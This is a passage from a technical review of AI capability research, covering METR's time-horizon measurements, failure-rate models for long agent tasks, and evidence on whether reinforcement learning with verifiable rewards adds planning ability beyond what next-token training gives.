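A chart of horizons with a logarithmic scale shows a rise from three minutes to 30 as the same distance as a rise from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether these steps are equally hard for AI, using METR's results for 26 models on the 228 tasks. In METR's formula, difficulty rises in a straight line with log₂(t). They replaced this term with a flexible curve f, shared by all the models, that could bend but never go down:

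log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂(t))

The fitted curve was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A task that takes a person 25 minutes was therefore hardly more difficult for the models than one that takes three, and the first tenfold increase in task length added much less difficulty than the second. The fitted curves also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's approach on every measure used.

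Most of that improvement came from older models, with horizons between two and 15 minutes. The finding matters for current models because nobody knows the curve's shape for tasks that take several days. Nguyen and Fithian warn that it could become flat or steep again, and that a straight-line fit would not show this. A rise in horizon from eight hours to 40 might then mean a small gain in ability or a very large one.

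They also nearly reproduced METR's original chart by rescaling each model's estimated ability, without converting it into human time. METR's horizons may therefore measure general ability on these tasks well even where the conversion into hours is wrong.

### A constant rate of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why success falls as tasks get longer. For every minute that a task would take a person, an agent has the same chance of failing, however far it has already got. This is the compounding formula with human minutes in place of tokens. If h is the 50% horizon, then:

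success on a task of t minutes = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

Ord calls h the agent's half-life, by analogy with radioactive decay. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-day tasks should complete a quarter of two-day tasks. Setting success to 0.8 gives the ratio of the two horizons:

80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon = ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 = 0.322

Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many steps in sequence, that failing any step fails the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes. METR's published pairs of horizons allow a rough test of this suggestion. The first pair below is from Ord's paper, and the others are from *tdko's Shortform* by the LessWrong user tdo (2025).

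| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon if the ratio were 0.322 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 | 19 minutes |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 | 30 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 | 44 minutes |

Ord considered the first ratio close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the data. But all three ratios are lower than predicted, and GPT-5's 80% horizon is little more than half the predicted length. The models attempted many of the same tasks, so the three results are not independent.

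In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton that added one parameter, k, to the formula:

success on a task of t minutes = 0.5^((t ÷ h)ᵏ)

With k = 1 this is the original model, and with k below 1 the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k were significantly below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6. At 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.322^(1 ÷ 0.6) = 0.15 of the 50% horizon, which is lower than GPT-5's ratio but closer to it than the 0.32 given by k = 1. For people, k was about 0.37, so a person would succeed more often on very long tasks than an agent with the same 50% horizon.

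Hamilton's curve and METR's logistic curve fit the data about equally well, but the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter on Hamilton's curve. Nobody can therefore say with much confidence how long a task these agents could finish 99 times out of 100.

Ord's revised conclusion may also be wrong. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that one cannot tell from a curve of success against length how the risk of failure changes within a task, because the tasks differ. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, the other half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and the failure rate is constant within every task. The agent then completes half the easy ten-hour tasks and almost none of the hard ones, or about 25% overall. It completes 12.5% of 20-hour tasks, twice the 6.25% that a single constant rate would imply. The failure rate seems to decline only because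 nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy ones.

Zhao proves that when the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for o3 and GPT-5, a logistic curve like METR's is compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within tasks. GPT-5's results suggest that tasks differ greatly, since it always solved some two-hour tasks and never solved others. Similarly, Nguyen and Fithian found across all 26 models that when a model attempted a task repeatedly, every attempt had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the time humans take had alone determined the odds of success.

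The shape of the curve is therefore weak evidence about why agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied constant-rate and logistic curves to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles and found that the two curves ranked the models similarly. It treats horizons as summaries of performance on one benchmark rather than measurements of a mechanism.

### What a long horizon shows about planning

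METR doesn't count a set of short, independent problems as one long task. It treats 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could do them in parallel. Its example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only in light of what the agent has already tried.

That example requires memory and persistence, but perhaps not much lookahead, because an agent can't plan how to fix a problem it hasn't discovered yet. An early bad choice also matters less the better the agent is at noticing and repairing its own mistakes.

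Knowledge can replace planning too. A task may take a person all day because they have to read the documentation for unfamiliar software, which a model may have learned during training. METR says AI agents are fast partly because they look up fewer things and often write code in one go. A model that writes a program in one go might be planning its structure or recalling a similar program.

The software supporting a model also affects the result. When METR ran five models on the same tasks with two different sets of supporting software, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with one of them, even though the tasks required just as much planning either way.

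Among very long projects, those that take people more time may not require an agent to look further ahead. Cotra, who works at METR, notes that a one-hour debugging task is nearly impossible to divide between people, while a project of several months usually consists of smaller pieces. If an agent could reliably do two-week tasks, a team of agents might keep making progress on a project of any size. Somebody would still have to divide up the work, and Cotra guesses that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. Much of the planning in a long project could therefore lie in dividing it up, and a test that supplied the pieces would not measure that planning.

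METR's judgment tasks don't settle how well a model plans. Designing a useful evaluation requires anticipating how models will behave and what the results will show, so failure at that task could reflect poor planning. But scoring a philosophical argument doesn't require planning any actions.

### Separating planning from the other demands

An evaluator can test how much a long task depends on planning by changing the need for planning while keeping the rest of the work the same. Suppose an agent has to build a database and then add a search function that works with only one of two storage formats. The instructions mention the search function from the start. In one version of the task, the agent can convert the data to the other format later, but in a second version it must keep the format it chose first. An agent that looks ahead should do about equally well on both versions, while one that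 relies on fixing mistakes should do worse on the second.

Researchers could also supply the plan, for instance by telling the agent which format to use and in what order to do the work. A plan contains knowledge as well as steps, so a control group should receive the relevant facts about the formats without being told which to choose. Researchers could also remove feedback by not letting the agent run its program before handing it in, but this would also prevent the agent from finding small slips that no plan would have avoided.

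Combining the two changes helps to separate these effects. Suppose the success rates were:

| | Agent can test its program | Agent cannot test its program |
|---|---|---|
| Agent makes its own plan | 75% | 30% |
| Researchers supply the plan | 85% | 70% |

Without testing, supplying the plan raises success by 40 percentage points, so the agent's own plans must often be poor or incomplete. With testing, the gain is only 10 points, because the agent can usually fix the errors its plans cause. An ordinary measurement would include only the 75% and miss the weakness in planning.

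No published study appears to have made all these changes on tasks as long as METR's, but some smaller experiments have made one or two of them. Sinha and colleagues supplied the plan in their addition task. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues came closer to agent work with a step-by-step simulator, in which models succeeded less often than when they wrote whole plans. The simulator added feedback, but it also made mistakes irreversible by ending the attempt after one illegal action. Letting the models undo illegal actions would show how much of the drop in success came from that rule.

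Zhao's experiments tested two open reasoning models on looking up items in lists, a task whose steps a program could check one by one, and changed only the task's length. Each problem came in two versions that began with the same steps, but one had twice as many steps as the other. In all four experiments, the models were less accurate on the shared steps in the longer version, so length did more than give them extra chances to fail. The longer lists in the prompt caused the largest part of this drop. On this task, then, models failed more often on longer problems partly because the longer prompt made even the first steps harder, regardless of how far ahead they had to plan.

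## Separating what next-token training gives from what outcome training adds

The planning scores of the leading models reflect outcome training as well as next-token training, and several things change at once between such a model and the base model it started from:

- The training signal changes from a loss on every token to a reward for the complete answer.
- The model learns from its own attempts instead of text that others wrote.
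- It gets extra practice on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, code and puzzles.
- Developers usually fine-tune it on good responses first, which *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as imitation of an expert.
- It writes more reasoning, so it spends more computation on each problem.

Any of these could raise a planning score. Extra practice on puzzles, for example, might help as much if the model learned by imitation. Corrêa and colleagues tentatively credit GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.1 to training for reasoning, which could include every item on the list.

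### How a reward changes a model

One widely used method of outcome training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and each attempt i receives a reward rᵢ. Training then uses the attempt's advantage:

advantage = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *Framing Goal-Directed Reasoning with Critique-Centric Refinement for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) notes that a program that verifies plans can supply the reward for planning problems. If a model writes eight plans and a validator accepts two, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each valid plan has an advantage of 1.73 and each invalid one has an advantage of −0.58.

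If all eight plans fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model therefore learns nothing from the hardest problems. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, more than 99% of groups of eight will contain only failures. Outcome training of this kind mostly strengthens what the model already does occasionally, so it matters what the base model can do given enough attempts.

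### What the base model can already do

Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. To estimate it for one problem, they sample n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt. If a model makes ten attempts at a problem and two are correct, pass@1 is 0.2. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five attempts, and 56 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252 ≈ 0.78. Researchers average pass@k over all problems.

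One model can have a much higher pass@1 than another but a lower pass@k. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while an outcome-trained copy has a 90% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest. With one attempt per problem, the copy solves 45% of the problems on average and the base model solves 5%. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model solves over 99% and the copy still solves only half.

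Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of reversal in mathematics, code and problems with images. The outcome-trained models did better with few attempts, but their starting models caught up and overtook them after tens or hundreds. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on those and on 821 new ones:

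| Training steps | Practice problems, pass@1 | Practice problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, pass@1 rose by another 16 points on the practice problems but by only 3 on the new ones, so most of the later gain did not carry over. Meanwhile, pass@256 fell on both sets.

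Yue and colleagues concluded that outcome training only made models more likely to produce reasoning that their base models could already produce. On a set of 30 competition problems, the base model solved 23 at least once and the outcome-trained version solved 19, all among those 23. By contrast, a model trained to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its own base model at every number of attempts. In this case, next-token training added abilities that outcome training had not, although DeepSeek-R1 had itself been through outcome training.

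### Lucky guesses

One objection is that a large k rewards guessing. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of probability questions whose answers took only 30 different values. A program that picked among those values at random would solve 97% of the questions within 100 attempts. In the path-star task, a model that picks one of five branches at random also has a pass@20 of 99%, although it cannot look ahead.

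Dragoi and colleagues suggest counting the problems that a model solves in at least a given share of its attempts. They tested an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model before and after outcome training, using mathematics problems unlike those in that training. Before it, the model solved 1.1% of the problems in at least 80% of its attempts. GRPO raised this to 12.0%, and the best method raised it to 23.3%. Outcome training clearly made the model more reliable, but Yue and colleagues don't dispute that effect.

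Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reply more directly in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They counted an answer as correct only if the reasoning that led to it was also correct, as judged by another language model. By this measure, an outcome-trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

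Yue and colleagues had checked by hand the base model's reasoning on 25 school mathematics problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of them. The sample is small and the problems are fairly easy. Their results on code are better evidence against guessing, because a program that passes all its tests is very unlikely to be a guess, and the base models caught up there too. However, Wen and colleagues cite another outcome-trained model that kept its lead on a newer coding test. Guessing probably explains part of the reversal in mathematics, but not all the results.

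A plan validator makes guessing much harder. With ten legal actions at each of 20 steps, a random plan has almost no chance of reaching a particular goal. But Yue and colleagues used no formal planning problems in their main experiments, and Wen and colleagues note that Shojaee and colleagues found a different pattern on complex puzzles than on mathematics.

On long plans, pass@k can also make an improvement in per-step reliability look like a new ability. Suppose a base model has the skills to solve a problem but makes a fatal mistake at 5% of steps, and outcome training cuts this to 1%. On a 300-step plan, 256 attempts by the base model have about a 1 in 19,000 chance of including a valid plan. The trained model succeeds on about 5% of attempts, so 256 attempts almost certainly include a valid plan. A test for new planning ability therefore needs fairly short plans with difficult choices.

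### Longer training and new strategies

Yue and colleagues may also have stopped training too early. *BroRL* (2025) cites an earlier project, ProRL, as showing that prolonged reinforcement learning can expand what a model can solve. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 problems. The model's pass@1 on logic puzzles rose by an average of 54.8 percentage points, but pass@1 cannot show whether it learned new strategies or used old ones more reliably. The starting model had also learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so it was not purely a product of next-token training on ordinary text.

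Cai and colleagues compared ordinary outcome training with a version designed to reach harder problems. In each of three rounds, they found problems that the model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on a teacher's reasoning for 20 of them, and then trained it with GRPO. Across five starting models, ordinary outcome training lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, while their method raised it by 9.8. This is good evidence that training can extend the range of problems a model can solve. But their method combines imitation with reward, and the imitation may have caused the gain, since it gave the model successful examples that its own attempts had not produced.

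Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, gives a mathematical account of the reversal. In this model, outcome training redistributes probability among a fixed list of strategies:

new probability of a strategy ∝ old probability × exp(τ × its average success rate)

Suppose strategy A always solves the first three of four problems, strategy B always solves only the fourth, and the base model uses each strategy half the time. At τ = 4, where τ measures the amount of training, the probability of using A rises to 0.88. Average pass@1 rises from 50% to 69%, but success on the fourth problem falls from 50% to 12%, and average pass@10 falls from 99.9% to 93%.

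Liu proved that if each strategy is the only way to solve some problem, any gain in pass@1 must reduce success on at least one problem. A reversal at large k is certain only if the base model's hardest problems also depend entirely on strategies with below-average success. If one strategy is never worse than the others, training can improve success on every problem at once. Liu concludes that reinforcement "cannot widen the reasoning frontier". The theorem explains how a reversal can happen, but it assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it does not settle whether outcome training can teach a new way to plan.

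### Imitation and reward from the same starting model

Comparing a base model with its outcome-trained version does not show what more imitation would have achieved. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied this question on a small scale in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*. They trained a one-layer transformer to write paths between pairs of nodes in a 100-node network. The prompt gave only the start and the goal, so the model had to store the connections in its weights. Training covered about 20% of the pairs, with ten randomly generated paths for each.

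Two copies of the same trained model then received further training. One kept imitating the same paths. The other wrote its own paths for the training pairs and received a reward of 1 for each valid one. On new pairs, the imitating copy got steadily worse, while the rewarded copy improved.

Their theory explains why imitation stalls. If the choice of the next node depends only on the current node and the goal, the ideal imitator reproduces the frequencies in its data:

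P(next node | goal, current node) = times this step occurs in the data ÷ times this goal and current node occur together

If training paths to node 9 go from node 5 to node 7 three times and to node 8 once, a model that imitates these paths perfectly will choose node 7 with probability 0.75 when it is at node 5 and heading for node 9. If no training path to node 9 passes through node 5, the loss doesn't determine what the model does in that situation, even if other paths contain enough information to work out a route.

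Wang and colleagues also proved that, in its simplest form, the reward-based loss is identical to the next-token loss on the valid paths the model has just generated. In their experiment, the advantage of reward therefore came from new data. As the model improved, it generated valid paths missing from the original set, which became its next training examples. The reward also provided outside information, because a program checked the paths against the whole network.

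The rewarded copy eventually wrote valid paths for all the training pairs but settled on a single path for each, and its accuracy on new pairs then declined. A penalty for moving away from the starting model preserved more variety but limited accuracy. Another method, Q-learning, trains the model to estimate the value of each possible next step. The Q-learning model failed almost completely when rewarded only for a complete valid path. When rewarded for reaching the goal and penalized for each illegal step, it did significantly better on new pairs than the other rewarded models and kept its variety.

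The experiment isolates the effect of the training signal, but it is weak evidence about large language models. The graph never changed, so the model could succeed by memorizing which nodes lead to which goals, whereas path-star tasks require it to search a new graph each time. The model also didn't write out any reasoning.

Experiments from 2026 use larger models but control less tightly for other differences. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) compares training by imitation with training by reward on abductive reasoning (finding the best explanation for a set of facts). Both methods started from the same model and used the same pool of problems and answer format. On Qwen3-4B, rewarding correct answers did better than imitating synthetic reasoning on every held-out task, and on a 7-billion-parameter model it did better on 9 of 11. The result depends partly on the quality of the synthetic reasoning.

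*Pixel is All You Need* (2026) tests small models that work through problems as a series of images. At 130 million parameters, models trained with reward did better on all six tasks than models trained to imitate optimal solutions, scoring 84.6% versus 39.0% on word problems. On one task, however, reward training also raised the average number of images produced before answering from 3.4 to 4.0, while imitation hardly changed it. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the extra steps.

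*CARL* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning also beats imitation on planning benchmarks, and gives two likely reasons. The reference answers usually omit the reasoning behind the plan, and they give only one plan where several would be valid. The first reason is as much a flaw in the comparison as an advantage of reinforcement learning, because imitation might do much better with examples that include the reasoning.

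Imitating bare plans can work very well on familiar problems. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) reports that an instruction-tuned 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, fine-tuned on solved problems, produced nearly perfect plans when the test problems resembled the training ones. A fair comparison therefore has to include problems of unfamiliar kinds or sizes, where imitation is more likely to fail.

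### Copying moves and scoring positions in chess

The amount of information in each training example also matters, even without any reward. Ruoss and colleagues trained three versions of a 9-million-parameter chess transformer, each on a different target taken from Stockfish. When the training data came from the same million games, the version that learned to copy Stockfish's best move solved 65.7% of the puzzles, the one that learned to estimate the chance of winning from a position solved 77.5%, and the one that learned to estimate that chance for each legal move solved 83.3%.

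A chess position has one best move but about 30 legal ones, so the version that scored moves had about 30 times as many examples. Ruoss and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 40 million examples for each version. In a tournament, the version that scored positions finished 264 rating points ahead of the one that copied moves, and the version that scored moves finished 252 ahead. On the usual rating scale, a player with a 250-point lead is expected to score about 81%, counting a draw as half a win. Scoring moves no longer had an advantage over scoring positions, but both remained much better than copying.

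Ruoss and colleagues suspect that copying does worse because it discards information. The best move alone does not show whether the second-best move is nearly as good or loses immediately. They expect that training on Stockfish's preferences over all the moves would close most of the gap, but they did not test this. The versions that score also use more computation during play, because they evaluate every legal move before choosing, while the copying version needs only one evaluation.

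The gap between the three versions shows that a weak result from copying expert moves does not prove that supervised training in general is weak. The gap cannot measure the effect of outcome training, because none of the versions received a reward for winning.

### An experiment that would separate the effects

No published study appears to have separated all these effects on planning problems. An experiment could start from one base model whose training text contains as little output as possible from outcome-trained models. Researchers would generate planning problems of mixed difficulty, including some that the base model occasionally solves, since outcome training needs some successes to learn from. They would then train copies of the model in three ways:

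| Training | Signal | Source of the plans |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a planner | Next-token loss | A classical planner |
| Imitating its own successes | Next-token loss | The base model's attempts, sampled once and filtered by a validator |
| Outcome training | Reward from a validator | The model's current attempts, sampled again as it improves |

Comparing a model trained to imitate its own successful plans with one trained to imitate plans from another source would show how much the source matters. Comparing the first model with one trained on outcomes would show how much continued exploration and learning from failures add.

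Each kind of training needs one copy of the model that answers immediately and another that writes out its reasoning first. For copies trained to imitate a planner, the reasoning could be a record of the planner's search, whereas reasoning taken from a leading language model would introduce the effects of that model's outcome training. Researchers should test every copy with and without written reasoning, because a model trained only with reasoning may fail without it only because the format is unfamiliar.

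Xu and colleagues used next-token training in their study of latent planning partly because reinforcement learning usually lets a model put its reasoning into intermediate tokens. To prevent this during outcome training, a validator could reject any answer that contains anything but actions. The model might still gain time to compute by starting with harmless, unnecessary actions, so researchers should also check whether the first action belongs to a shortest plan.

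Matching the computation is harder than matching the number of problems, because outcome training has to generate many attempts for each update. The total should include the computation for those attempts, and the copies trained by imitation should get the same total through more examples or more passes over them. Several runs of each version would show how much the results depend on chance, which had a large effect in the path-star experiments.

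The test problems should be new, with some larger than those in training, some with renamed actions, and some from domains absent from training. Researchers would report pass@1 and pass@k for every copy and for the base model. Suppose the copy trained to imitate a planner solves 20% of the problems without written reasoning and 35% with it, while the outcome-trained copy solves 24% without it and 70% with it. Outcome training would then add 4 percentage points without written reasoning and 35 with it, so most of its benefit would come from better use of written reasoning rather than better latent planning. If the base model also solved 70% of the same problems within 256 attempts, outcome training would probably have made existing strategies more reliable instead of adding new ones.
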